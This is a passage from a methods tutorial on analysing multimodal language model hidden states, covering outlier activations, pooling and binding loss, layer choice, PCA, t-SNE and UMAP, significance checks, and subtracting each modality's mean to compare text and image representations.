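The simplest step is to leave the first token out of the average. It is usually the same start marker in every prompt, so dropping it loses nothing of interest. This doesn't help with image tokens, whose spikes have no fixed position. For those, a researcher can apply the test in *Mind the Spike* and exclude any token with a value on one of the model's known spike dimensions that is at least 1,000 times the layer's median magnitude and at least 100 in absolute terms. A common alternative compares a token's largest value on those dimensions with the typical size of its own values, but it selected 83–100% of image tokens in 21 of the 25 models.

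Another remedy is to divide each hidden state by its length before averaging. The outlier in the 24-token example then adds a vector of length 0.04 to the average instead of 41.7. The division also discards any real information in the lengths. Dividing the averaged vector by its length instead is not equivalent, because the outlier has already changed that vector's direction.

For rogue dimensions, the remedy is standardisation. From each dimension, one subtracts its mean over the whole data set and then divides by its standard deviation:

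z = (x − μ)/σ

This is particularly relevant to PCA, which favours dimensions with large variance. Timkey and van Schijndel compared how well the similarity between word vectors matched human judgements after several corrections, and standardisation gave the most consistent improvement. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance. Text and image inputs should share one μ and one σ, because standardising them separately would also remove the average difference between the modalities, and whether to remove it is a separate decision.

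Another correction in that comparison removes the top few principal components. This makes little sense before a PCA plot, which would otherwise show those components.

Extreme values can affect what a model does. When Ngnawé and colleagues suppressed the image spikes, eight of the ten models behaved almost exactly as before, but only 13% of Pixtral-12B's captions stayed identical, compared with 63% when they removed a random direction instead. The corrections also change what a plot shows. If two clusters merge once the outliers are gone, the outliers were separating them, so it is best to show the plot with and without the corrections.

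### What an average leaves out

The phrases "a red circle and a blue square" and "a blue circle and a red square" contain the same words. At the embedding layer, before any attention, their averages are exactly equal. From the first attention layer on, the state at "circle" can include information from the colour word before it, so the averages can differ. Whether they do depends on how the model stores the combination. If the state for a red circle were just the sum of a vector for red and a vector for circle, the averages would still be equal, because

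(red + circle) + (blue + square) = (blue + circle) + (red + square)

Only what the model adds beyond this sum can survive the averaging.

The binding problem is the task of working out which properties belong to which object. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information vision encoders retain. They trained probes to identify which objects a scene contained, not just which colours and shapes appeared in it. The full set of patch vectors held nearly all of the binding information, while the encoder's single summary vector held less than half. The summary vector is a special token and not an average, so the result is only indirect evidence about mean pooling. They also found that the binding information in the summary vector was mostly quadratic, meaning that a probe had to multiply dimensions together to recover most of it. Each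 axis of a PCA plot is a weighted sum of dimensions, so the plot could miss the binding information even where the pooled vector contains it.

Language models that take images may be especially vulnerable to this loss. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that such models bind properties to objects through a spatial index, an internal label for a location that does not depend on what is there. Averaging over positions mixes these labels. Comparisons between text and images are also harder to interpret. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP, the encoder used in LLaVA, treats a scene as an unordered collection of objects and properties when it matches captions to images, but not when it represents text or images alone. A text dot next to its matching image dot may therefore mean only that both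 inputs contain circles, squares, red and blue.

Mean pooling nevertheless works well in text search, which can make these concerns look academic. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, explain why the success may not carry over. Two texts can have the same average token vector while their tokens are spread out quite differently. They measure the resulting loss as

(1 − d(mean)) × d(spread)

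where d(mean) is the distance between the two averages and d(spread) the difference between the two patterns of spread, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The loss is large when the averages agree and the spreads do not. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, it averaged 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, a version of BERT trained to produce text embeddings. Most of the other trained encoders also had lower values than the models they came from, because their tokens lie closer to the average of their text. Multimodal language models are trained to predict text, not to produce useful averages, so they may not have this protection.

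A researcher can test whether averaging loses information about arrangement by adding pairs of scenes that differ only in arrangement, such as a red circle beside a blue square and a blue circle beside a red square. If the averaged vectors for such a pair are no further apart than those for two drawings of the same scene, a plot of these vectors cannot support any claim about how the model represents arrangements.

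Loss of binding also complicates the main result of *How Vision Becomes Language*. For six types of question about photographs, Wu and colleagues averaged image tokens and question tokens separately at all 32 layers of two LLaVA models. They estimated how much information about the correct answer each average provides, and how much is available only from both together. At the last layer of LLaVA-1.5, about 82% of the information came from the question average alone and about 6% from the image average alone. The paper's summary gives the share available only from both as below 2%, but the averages it reports for the six tasks give about 6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into its language states early on, and does not combine the two at the end.

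To check whether the choice of pooling mattered, Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with max pooling and with an attention-weighted average of the question tokens. They report that the curves kept their general shape and turning points, with mild changes in size, but they give no figures. They did not test the last token, the position from which the model produces its answer.

The check makes it less likely that the broad pattern depends on equal weighting. It provides little evidence about the joint part, where Wu and colleagues expect the link between an object and its properties to appear. All three rules reduce the image to one vector without recording which value came from which patch. If that step discards the link between "circle" and "red", the joint part will be small even if the model represents that link. Wu and colleagues list mean pooling among the approximations that make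 their absolute values uncertain.

### Choosing a layer

Layer numbers aren't directly comparable between models of different depths, so researchers often give the relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 is at 50% in a 32-layer model and at 44% in a 36-layer one. Relative depth is only a rough guide, given the differences Yu and Lee found between models.

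The best depth also depends on the tokens. Wang and colleagues found that prompt tokens matched the image model best at intermediate layers and generated tokens at late ones. Outliers can also make a layer look worse than it is. Earlier studies concluded that the last layers of text models represent word meaning poorly, but Timkey and van Schijndel found that after standardisation these layers matched human judgements about as well as the middle ones, or better. A sudden change between neighbouring layers may also be due to outliers. In one image that Ngnawé and colleagues traced through Qwen3-VL-8B, an ordinary image token became massive at block 16, close to the middle of the network. An average over image tokens could shift sharply there even if the model's representation of the scene stayed the same.

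Reporting every layer takes almost no extra compute, because one run of the model produces all the hidden states. A paper can show plots at several fixed depths and a curve of some measure of separation at each layer.

Showing only the most striking layer is a form of selective reporting. Suppose a test for some pattern has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each layer. With 33 sets of hidden states, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³³, or about 82%, if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%. Comparing two such models gives 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs of layers to choose from.

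*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) demonstrated the effect with random numbers in place of hidden states. The highest similarity score between two artificial models was systematically larger when each had 128 layers than when each had two, even though the numbers had no real similarity. The paper's correction, which *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also uses, can also be applied to text and images. One shuffles which text belongs to which image, using the same shuffle at every layer, then recomputes all the scores and records the highest. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score gets by chance, and the best score with the correct pairs has to exceed that level.

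Using a single layer is also defensible if the researcher chooses it before looking at the result. For each model, Agarwal picked the layer where plain mean pooling worked best on the training data, so that the choice would not favour the pooling rule that later performed best. For a projection, a researcher can choose the layer using half of the scenes and plot the other half.

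## Fitting PCA and reading the plot

In the study design above, pooling leaves 200 vectors at each layer, one for each description and one for each picture. In a model like LLaVA-1.5, each vector holds 4,096 numbers. PCA reduces these to two, so the vector can be plotted as a point. Elman applied PCA to hidden states as early as 1991. He used a simple recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, and traced how its state moved from word to word, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

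### From pooled vectors to coordinates

The pooled vectors form a matrix X with n = 200 rows, one per input, and p = 4,096 columns. The calculation has four steps, which *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes in full.

1. Centre the data. Compute the mean vector μ over all rows and subtract it from every row. The cloud of points keeps its shape but now sits around the origin.
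2. Find the components. The variance of the points along a direction a of length 1 is aᵀCa, where C is the covariance matrix. The directions that make this as large as possible, each perpendicular to the ones before, satisfy Ca = λa. They are the eigenvectors of C, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction. PC1 has the largest eigenvalue, PC2 the next largest, and so on.
3. Project. The coordinate of an input x on component k is (x − μ) · aₖ. The coordinates on PC1 and PC2 give the dot's position.
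4. Compute the explained variance. For component k, this is λₖ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Software usually applies a singular value decomposition to the centred data, which gives the same result without computing the covariance matrix, which would have almost 17 million entries here. Since 200 centred vectors span at most 199 dimensions, at most 199 components have any variance, however large the model is. Standardising the dimensions first, the remedy for rogue dimensions, changes the components and the percentages of variance they explain, so a caption should state whether the researcher did it.

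No other flat two-dimensional view of the data retains more variance. PCA drops coordinates and leaves the remaining ones alone, so it can shrink the distance between two points but never stretch it. Two dots that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full space. Two dots that lie close together may still be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out. (This holds only if the software has not rescaled the components to equal variance, which some programs offer as an option.)

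The amount of variance the plot leaves out differs widely between datasets. In Jolliffe and Cadima's example, which has nine measurements for each of 88 fossil teeth, the first two components account for over 95% of the variance. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn each of 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs into a vector of 768 numbers. The first two components of those vectors accounted for 6.6% of the variance.

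### Flipped signs and rotated components

If a direction a satisfies Ca = λa, so does −a. The sign of every component is therefore arbitrary, and two programs can produce mirror images of the same plot. If text dots lie on the right at layer 15 and on the left at layer 16, the arbitrary sign may be the only reason. A fixed convention, such as always putting the text average on the right, prevents these flips. Comparisons of components from two fits should use the absolute value of the cosine between them, as *Benchmarking principal component analysis for large-scale single-cell RNA-sequencing* does for different PCA programs.

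Components with similar variances are less stable, because a small sampling error can rotate them into one another. Suppose two perpendicular directions have true variances of 1.05 and 1.00, and that chance gives them a covariance of 0.05 in the sample. The fitted components are then off by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = (2 × 0.05) / (1.05 − 1.00) = 2

so θ is about 32 degrees. If the variances were 10 and 1, the same error would rotate the components by a third of a degree.

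The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. It bounds the angle between a true component and its estimate using the error in the covariance matrix divided by the gap between that component's variance and its neighbours' variances. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) interprets the error as noise and the gap as signal strength. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) proves a version that requires only the true variances to be well separated.

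For a two-dimensional plot, the gap in explained variance between PC2 and PC3 is the one that matters. If it is small, the two components can rotate into each other, and the vertical axis then shows a different property of the data. Rotation between PC1 and PC2 only turns the plot, leaving the distances between points unchanged.

Having far more dimensions than inputs also makes components unreliable. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives a formula for the simplest case, one true component in noise that is equally strong in every dimension. With c as the number of dimensions per input and ω as the component's variance relative to the noise in one dimension, the squared cosine between the true and the estimated component tends to

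(ω² − c) / (ω² + cω)

or to zero if ω² is less than c. With 4,096 dimensions and 200 inputs, c is about 20.5. A component with ω = 100 comes out 24 degrees off, and one with ω = 5 comes out 79 degrees off, which is hardly better than a random direction. Hidden states probably do better than this, because their variance is concentrated in fewer dimensions. But the warning applies to exactly the components that people most want to interpret, since the difference between texts and images is usually strong and differences in content are weaker.

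### Why PC1 is so often text against image

Take equal numbers of texts and images. Let d be the modality offset, the mean text vector minus the mean image vector, and let S be the covariance within each group, which for simplicity is the same for both. The overall mean lies halfway between the group means, so each centred vector is

±d/2 + e

with a plus for texts and a minus for images, where e is the input's deviation from the mean of its own group. The covariance matrix is the average of this vector multiplied by its own transpose. The products of d and e average to zero, because the deviations within each group do, and what remains is

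C = S + ¼ddᵀ

The second term adds |d|²/4 to the variance along d and nothing to the variance perpendicular to it. So if the offset is large enough, the first component reflects the offset rather than the differences in content.

How large is that? Write λmax for the greatest variance in any direction within a group and θ for the angle between PC1 and d. The variance along PC1 is at most λmax + (|d|²/4)cos²θ. It must also be at least |d|²/4, because PC1 has the greatest variance of any direction and the variance along d is already that large. Together these give

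sin²θ ≤ 4λmax / |d|²

If |d|²/4 is 20 times λmax, PC1 lies within 13 degrees of the modality offset.

A miniature example has only four inputs and two dimensions:

- text about a cat: (5, 1)
- text about a dog: (5, −1)
- image of a cat: (−5, 1)
- image of a dog: (−5, −1)

The mean is (0, 0). The variance is 25 along the horizontal direction and 1 along the vertical, for a total of 26. PC1 is therefore modality, which explains 25/26 (96.2%) of the variance, and PC2 is content, which explains 3.8%. Keeping only PC1 because it explains 96.2% of the variance would discard everything this toy model represents about cats and dogs, even though the model represents the animal in exactly the same way for text and images.

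Removing just one input, the image of a dog, moves the mean of the remaining three points off-centre and tilts PC1 by about 6 degrees towards the content direction. PC1 then mixes modality with content, because the remaining images are all of cats. The relative sizes of the groups also matter. If a share q of the inputs is text, the factor ¼ in the formula becomes q(1 − q), which falls to 0.09 when 90% of the inputs are text. *Theoretical Formulation of Principal Components Analysis*, a study of PCA in population genetics, likewise finds that with large samples the pattern depends on the groups' proportions and hardly on the total number of inputs.

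The offset can be PC1 even if it explains only a small share of the variance. Suppose the vectors within each group vary in 1,000 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and the offset has length 10. The variance is then 26 along the offset and 1 in every other direction. With enough inputs, PC1 will be the offset, and the plot will show two tight clusters ten standard deviations apart. But PC1 explains only 26/1,025, or 2.5%, of the variance. In the full space, two texts are typically √2,000 ≈ 44.7 apart, while a text and an image are typically √2,100 ≈ 45.8 apart, which is only 2.5% further. The plot shows the offset correctly but is very misleading about how far apart the inputs are.

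Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured how closely real data fit this picture in CLIP and SigLIP, two families of models that map images and texts into a shared space. They fitted PC1 to images and texts together on half of the data and tested it on the other half. Across 23 combinations of model and data set, PC1 captured between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text averages. This share can be high even when PC1 explains little of the variance. In the example with 1,000 directions, PC1 would capture 100% of the distance between the averages but 2.5% of the variance.

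In these models, position along PC1 alone distinguished every image from every text. PC2 distinguished them poorly, and 460 random directions did no better on average than guessing. However, the vectors came from the models' final outputs, not from the middle of a language model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that the alignment of PC1 with the offset there varies by model and layer.

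*Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* explains that, given enough data, K distinct groups produce K − 1 components that separate them. The study of animals and vehicles has four groups, so it can produce three such components. If the effects are perpendicular, one component separates text from images, another separates animals from vehicles, and the third captures the interaction, which is how much the difference between animals and vehicles changes from text to images. The interaction is zero in the four-point example because the points form a rectangle. In a real model, it directly measures whether the two modalities organise content differently, but a plot of PC1 and PC2 may well leave it out.

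### Fitting on both modalities, on one, or on a reference set

PCA does not need every input for the fit. A researcher can compute μ and the components from some inputs and then project others with the same formula, (x − μ) · aₖ. The choice can change the picture completely, as the coordinates of the four points show:

| Component and inputs used to fit it | Text, cat | Text, dog | Image, cat | Image, dog |
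|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1, all four points | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| PC2, all four points | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| PC1, the two texts only | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| PC1, the two cats only | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 |

If PCA is fitted on the texts alone, PC1 is the difference between cat and dog, and the images land exactly on the matching texts. The images are actually 10 units away in a direction that the fit left out, so a reader would wrongly conclude that there is no modality gap. This kind of plot is still useful for checking whether images vary along the same directions as texts, provided the caption also gives each point's distance from the plotted plane. The square of that distance is |x − μ|² minus the sum of the squares of the plotted coordinates. In the example, the distance is 0 for the texts and 10 for the images.

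In real models, the offset usually also has some component along the text directions, which shifts the image dots to one side as a group. Subtracting each modality's own mean before projecting would remove that shift, but the plot could no longer show a gap.

*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) reports measurements for the opposite case, when the fit uses only the non-text inputs. The study fitted PCA to the vectors that a connector passes to the language model and compared how much these vectors and text vectors vary along each component. In models whose speech encoders had no training to match text, the top component held 51–79% of the variance for speech, and the variance of text along it was at most 3.4% of the variance of speech. A variance ratio of 3.4% is a standard deviation ratio of 18%, so the text dots would form a narrow band in a wide cloud of speech dots. The texts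 differ mostly in directions that this fit ignored, so the narrow band does not show that the model barely distinguishes one text from another. An image model with the DINOv2 encoder had the same variance ratio, but its top component held only 8% of the variance.

Another option is to fit PCA to each modality separately and compare the two sets of components. The proper comparison uses principal angles, which match each direction in one subspace with the nearest direction in the other. Laying one plot over the other doesn't work, because each has its own axes with arbitrary signs. Even with principal angles, one well-matched direction is weak evidence of shared content. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared visual and text subspaces this way in 13 models, once with real images and once with noise in their place. The cosine for the best-matched pair of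 directions was about the same for both, and in some cases higher for noise. The drop in cosine from the best-matched pair to the next was more informative, because it was larger for noise in all 13 models.

A fixed reference set suits a study with several conditions. For the animals and vehicles, this could be the 200 vectors for plain descriptions and plain pictures. The researcher fits PCA to those vectors, then projects the conditions with captions, blank pictures and mismatched pictures onto the same axes. If a dot moves between conditions, its vector has changed, whereas with a new fit for each condition the axes might have moved instead. However, the plot cannot show any kind of variation that the reference set lacks. In the last row of the table, the reference set has no dogs, so each dog lands on top of the matching cat.

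For a plot of text against image, it is usually most informative to fit PCA jointly on equal numbers of matched inputs, and to fit it separately on one modality to examine shared content. Any paper should state which fit it used, because the choice can produce a desired picture. PCA plots have been standard in population genetics for years, and *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* argues from twelve test cases that they depend heavily on which people the sample includes. It also found that the share of variance explained falls as the sample grows.

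### t-SNE and UMAP

PCA can only show the data from one angle. UMAP and t-SNE instead place each dot freely on the page to keep inputs that are neighbours in the full space close together in the plot.

Following the notation in Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, t-SNE first gives every pair of inputs a neighbour probability:

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²)

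The sum runs over all the inputs other than i. Nearby inputs get a high probability and distant ones almost none, and σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls off around input i. Averaging the values for both directions and dividing by the number of inputs gives a symmetric Pᵢⱼ. A similar formula, with a slower fall-off, turns the distances between dots on the page into Qᵢⱼ. The program then moves the dots to minimise

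Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

which is small when inputs with a high P also have a high Q.

The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each input should have. An input that spreads its probability evenly over 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The program adjusts each σᵢ until every input reaches the chosen value, so σᵢ is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. This evens out the sizes of the clusters in the plot. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and both come out about the same size.

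UMAP first builds a graph that links each input to its nearest neighbours and gives each link a strength. It then arranges the dots on the page so that their graph resembles the original, measuring the difference with cross-entropy. De Bodt and colleagues explain both methods as a balance of forces, in which neighbours attract one another and all points repel. UMAP's clusters look tighter because its attraction is stronger, so their tightness is not evidence about the model.

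Neither method preserves the gaps between clusters. In the t-SNE formula, a text and an image in separate clusters have a P close to zero, so their term in the sum is close to zero wherever the two dots end up. Repulsion pushes the dots apart, but no term makes the gap match the original distance. In one of Wattenberg and colleagues' tests, there were three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the plot showed these distances well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexity values they tried showed the distances well.

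Bergam and colleagues prove the stronger result that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged. The constant multiplies the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by the same factor, which cancels. In the example with 1,000 directions, squared distances were about 2,000 within a modality and 2,100 between modalities. Data with squared distances of 100 and 200 would produce the same plot, even though a text and an image would then be 41% further apart than two texts, instead of 2.5%. Two clean clusters in a t-SNE plot can therefore come from a very small difference in distance. Bergam and colleagues also show that when all distances are within 1% of each other, tiny changes to the data can produce almost any plot.

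The researchers built these constructions to mislead, and most data sets are not adversarial. But the conditions are not unusual, since distances in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can even help, because unrelated noise in many dimensions has roughly that effect. This helps explain why t-SNE and UMAP separated de Bodt and colleagues' Wikipedia paragraphs into recognisable topics, such as mathematics and video games, while PCA blurred them together.

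The choice of method therefore depends on the question. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that used projections and compared the tasks in them with earlier tests of each method. They conclude that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging distances, cluster density or how well labelled classes separate. Colouring dots by modality to see how far apart the modalities are is a task of this last kind. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts widely use PCA to look for clusters, although it is less suited to that.

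Jeon and colleagues list finding outliers among the tasks that suit t-SNE, but Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE plot cannot show one point as far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. For hidden states, the proof matters more because massive activations can be so extreme. A PCA plot will usually reveal an input that a massive activation has distorted, but a t-SNE plot may hide it.

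PCA should be the main plot for comparing text with images. A t-SNE or UMAP plot is a good way to look for unexpected groups, such as pictures that share a drawing style, but any such group then needs its own test. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical study of the method, warns against accepting insights from UMAP without experimental validation.

### Checking what the plot seems to show

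The easiest check is to print each component's share of the variance on its axis, as in "PC1 (41%)" and "PC2 (7%)", and to state in the caption that the plot leaves out the other 52%. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend drawing both axes to the same scale, which most plotting software does not do by default. If the four-point example is stretched to fill a square page, the distance from cat to dog looks as large as the distance from text to image, although it is only a fifth as large.

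No percentage of explained variance guarantees that a plot is trustworthy, because components with little variance can still contain information that matters. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) projected the outputs of each layer of an image classifier onto increasing numbers of components and trained simple classifiers on the results. In the second half of the network, components with only 20–40% of the variance were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy. In earlier layers, one of the simple classifiers kept improving as they added components with very little variance.

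It is more useful to report how much of a specific difference the plot retains. Sharma and Saxena's measure for modality works equally well for content. One subtracts the average vehicle vector from the average animal vector and computes what share of the result's squared length lies in the plotted plane. If the share is 5%, overlapping animal and vehicle dots are no evidence that the model confuses animals with vehicles.

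Refitting on resampled data shows whether the axes are stable. For the study above, this means drawing 100 scenes at random with replacement, keeping each description with its picture, and refitting PCA, perhaps 200 times. The comparison should use the absolute cosine for individual components and principal angles for the plane they span. If the plane is stable but the axes are not, the plot only rotates between fits. In Sharma and Saxena's data, PC1 from one half of the inputs had a cosine of at least 0.998 with PC1 from the other half. Later components are usually less stable. In the benchmark of PCA programs for gene-expression data, later components became inaccurate when the fit used only a sample of the cells, and outliers sometimes influenced them.

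Shuffling the labels tests whether a visible grouping could be chance. The researcher picks a number that measures the pattern, such as the distance between the animal and vehicle averages in the plot. They then reassign "animal" and "vehicle" at random among the scenes, keeping each scene's description and picture under the same label, and recompute the number. PCA doesn't use the labels, so the dots stay where they are and thousands of shuffles take seconds. If 20 of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one, a distance that large has roughly a 2% chance of arising by accident. To test modality, the researcher instead swaps the labels "text" and "image" within randomly chosen pairs. Neither test covers shapes such as curves, which PCA can produce even from random walks.

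Clusters also need measuring in the full space. A common measure is the silhouette score. For each input, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and its average over all inputs ranges from −1 to 1, with values near zero for groups that hardly separate. In the example with 1,000 directions, it is about 0.8 in the plane of PC1 and PC2 and 0.02 in the full space. Yet a linear classifier could tell texts from images there almost without error, because the groups are ten standard deviations apart along the offset. Both results are correct. The classifier shows that the hidden states contain the modality, and the silhouette score shows that modality has little effect on which inputs are near each other. A paper that reports only one of them invites the wrong conclusion about the other.

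Automatic clustering can't replace these measures, because its results depend heavily on the number of dimensions. In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) clustered 24,000 averaged vectors at each of several layers in a model that controls robots. They found an average of 15,704 clusters in the original vectors, many with a single member, and 26 after reducing the vectors to 100 dimensions with PCA. The silhouette scores were 0.08 and 0.13, so neither set of clusters was well separated. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running any such analysis on two-dimensional coordinates, because the results would reflect the plot's distortions.

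### Choosing the view before looking

Ten components form 45 pairs, so a model with 40 layers gives 45 × 40 = 1,800 two-component plots of the same inputs. The risk of selective reporting is therefore much greater than with a choice of layer alone. At the same 5% rate of false alarms, about 90 of these plots would show some pattern by chance. The choices of pooling rule, standardisation and inputs for the fit multiply the options further. Switching to t-SNE adds the perplexity and the random starting position. Wattenberg and colleagues got dramatic clumps from 500 points of random noise at a perplexity of 2.

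The remedy is to write down the layer, the pooling rule, the inputs used to fit PCA and the pair of components before making any plot. PC1 and PC2 from the layer at half depth are a reasonable default. An alternative is to choose the view using half of the scenes, then project the other half onto the same axes without refitting.

If the search used all the scenes, the correction for picking the best layer applies here too, except that the score for each shuffle is now its highest among all 1,800 plots. The scores must be comparable between layers, and raw distances aren't, because hidden states grow with depth. Dividing the distance between the group averages by the spread within the groups solves this. De Bodt and colleagues also ask researchers to report which methods and settings they tried, so the caption for a pattern on PC4 and PC7 at layer 23 should mention the other 1,799 plots.

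## Separating the kind of input from its content

In a joint plot of texts and images, the offset between them can dominate PC1 and hide how the model arranges their content. A researcher can subtract the offset and fit PCA again to see whether a text about a cat and a picture of a cat occupy matching positions.

### Subtracting each modality's mean

Ordinary PCA subtracts one mean from all the vectors, which leaves the offset intact. Centring by modality subtracts the text mean from the texts and the image mean from the images:

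t′ = t − μ(text)
v′ = v − μ(image)

In the four-point example, the text mean is (5, 0) and the image mean is (−5, 0).

| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text, cat | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Text, dog | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Image, cat | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Image, dog | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |

Each text now lies exactly on its matching image. No horizontal variance is left, so PC1 is content and explains 100% of the remaining variance. This is 1 of the original 26 units, so the caption should add that centring removed 96.2% of the variance.

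Subtracting the text mean and the image mean forces both sets of dots to have the same centre, so the shared centre is not a finding. The informative result is that the text dots for cats land on the image dots for cats, and likewise for dogs. A researcher can make the test stricter by estimating the two means on half of the pairs and plotting the other half, as Sharma and Saxena did.

Centring also leaves some differences between the modalities. If images vary twice as much as texts, the image dots will surround the text dots even when the means coincide. Sharma and Saxena still found a separation between the text and image distributions in CLIP and SigLIP after centring, in 21 of 23 combinations of model and data set.

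### When the two sets differ in content

Now suppose the text set has three cats and one dog, and the image set has one cat and three dogs. The model still represents each animal in exactly the same way in both modalities, at 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog on the vertical axis. The text mean on that axis is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the image mean is −0.5. After centring, the positions are:

| Animal | Text | Image |
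|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dog | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The text cats and the image cat had the same vertical coordinate before centring, and now they are 1 unit apart. Centring removed some content along with the modality, because cats were more common among the text inputs than among the images in this data set. A text cat is now as far from the image dogs as from the image cat.

Suppose a share p of the texts and a share q of the images show cats, and the rest show dogs. Centring the texts and images separately moves matching items apart by (p − q) times the distance between cat and dog. Once p − q exceeds one half, text cats lie closer to image dogs than to image cats. For example, if cats start at 1 and dogs at −1, and there are nine cats and one dog in text but one cat and nine dogs in images, centring puts a text cat at 0.2, an image dog at −0.2 and an image cat at 1.8. A reader of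 that plot could wrongly conclude that the model confuses cats with dogs.

Matched pairs prevent this, since every text has a picture with the same content and p equals q for every property, including ones the researcher never labelled. But the balance is easy to lose later. If a researcher drops every input the model answered wrongly, and the model fails mostly on pictures with many objects, the image set ends up with fewer large numbers than the text set. Dropping the whole pair avoids this. If the sets are already unbalanced, the researcher can average the cats and the dogs separately within each modality and use the midpoint of the two averages as that modality's mean. This gives 0 for both modalities in the example, but it corrects only for labelled properties.

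Another option is to estimate the image mean from pictures with almost no content, such as the randomly coloured images D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) used in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. They first computed a "refusal direction" from text alone, by subtracting the average last-token state for requests the model accepts from the average for requests it refuses. They then made a PCA plot of one layer of Gemma 3 with both groups of text requests and 100 safe and unsafe images. Before centring, both safe and unsafe images lay far along the refusal direction. After they subtracted the average state for the coloured images, unsafe images moved towards the refused texts and safe ones towards the accepted texts.

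Subtracting the same vector from every image doesn't change the images' positions relative to each other, so the safe and unsafe images were just as far apart along the refusal direction before the subtraction. It only moved the images relative to the texts. D'Incà and colleagues also measured the separation with cosines, and it rose in all three models they tested. Cosines depend on where the origin is, and a large component shared by all the images makes them all look similar by this measure. Before the subtraction, this shared offset obscured the separation in both the cosines and the plot.

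### Measures to report with the plot

A centred plot can still mislead, because it shows only two dimensions and readers tend to accept loose matches. Four measures can test the same claim in the full space. Below, tᵢ and vᵢ are the text and image vectors of pair i, and n is the number of pairs.

**Matched minus mismatched similarity.** This is the average cosine between partners minus the average cosine between items that don't belong together:

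D = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(tᵢ, vᵢ) − (1/(n(n − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(tᵢ, vⱼ)

D is zero on average if the pairing makes no difference. Before centring, matched pairs in the four-point example have a cosine of −24/26 = −0.923 and mismatched pairs have a cosine of −1, so the difference D is only 0.077. After centring, D is 2, its maximum. D is small before centring because the offset lengthens the vectors, and cosines divide by their lengths. With dot products instead, the offset would cancel exactly and the difference would be 2 both before and after centring.

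A small positive D can therefore occur when the content matches perfectly but the gap is very large, or when the match is only crude. If a beach photograph is compared with a mismatched caption about a kitchen, the model needs only a rough sense of the scene to do well. For the study of animals and vehicles, a harder comparison uses mismatched pairs that show the same animals but different numbers of them.

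**Retrieval.** For each text, find the image with the most similar vector, and count how often it is the partner:

R = (number of texts whose nearest image is their partner) / n

Random guessing gives 1/n, or 1% for 100 pairs. Running the test from images to texts as well is useful because a few unusual images can be the nearest one for many different texts. R does not measure how much closer the partner is than the next candidate, and it counts choosing a near-duplicate of the right scene as a complete failure.

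The result depends on which items are in the pool. In the uncentred four-point example, if the pool contains only images, the nearest item to the text cat is the image cat, at a distance of 10, and R is 100%. If the pool also contains the texts, the nearest item is the text dog, at a distance of 2, and R is 0%.

A related measure finds the k texts nearest to a given text and the k images nearest to its paired image, then counts the scenes that appear in both lists. The offset doesn't affect this count because the measure compares texts only with texts and images only with images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that the expected fraction of shared neighbours for unrelated data is k/(n − 1), or about 10% for 10 neighbours among 100 scenes.

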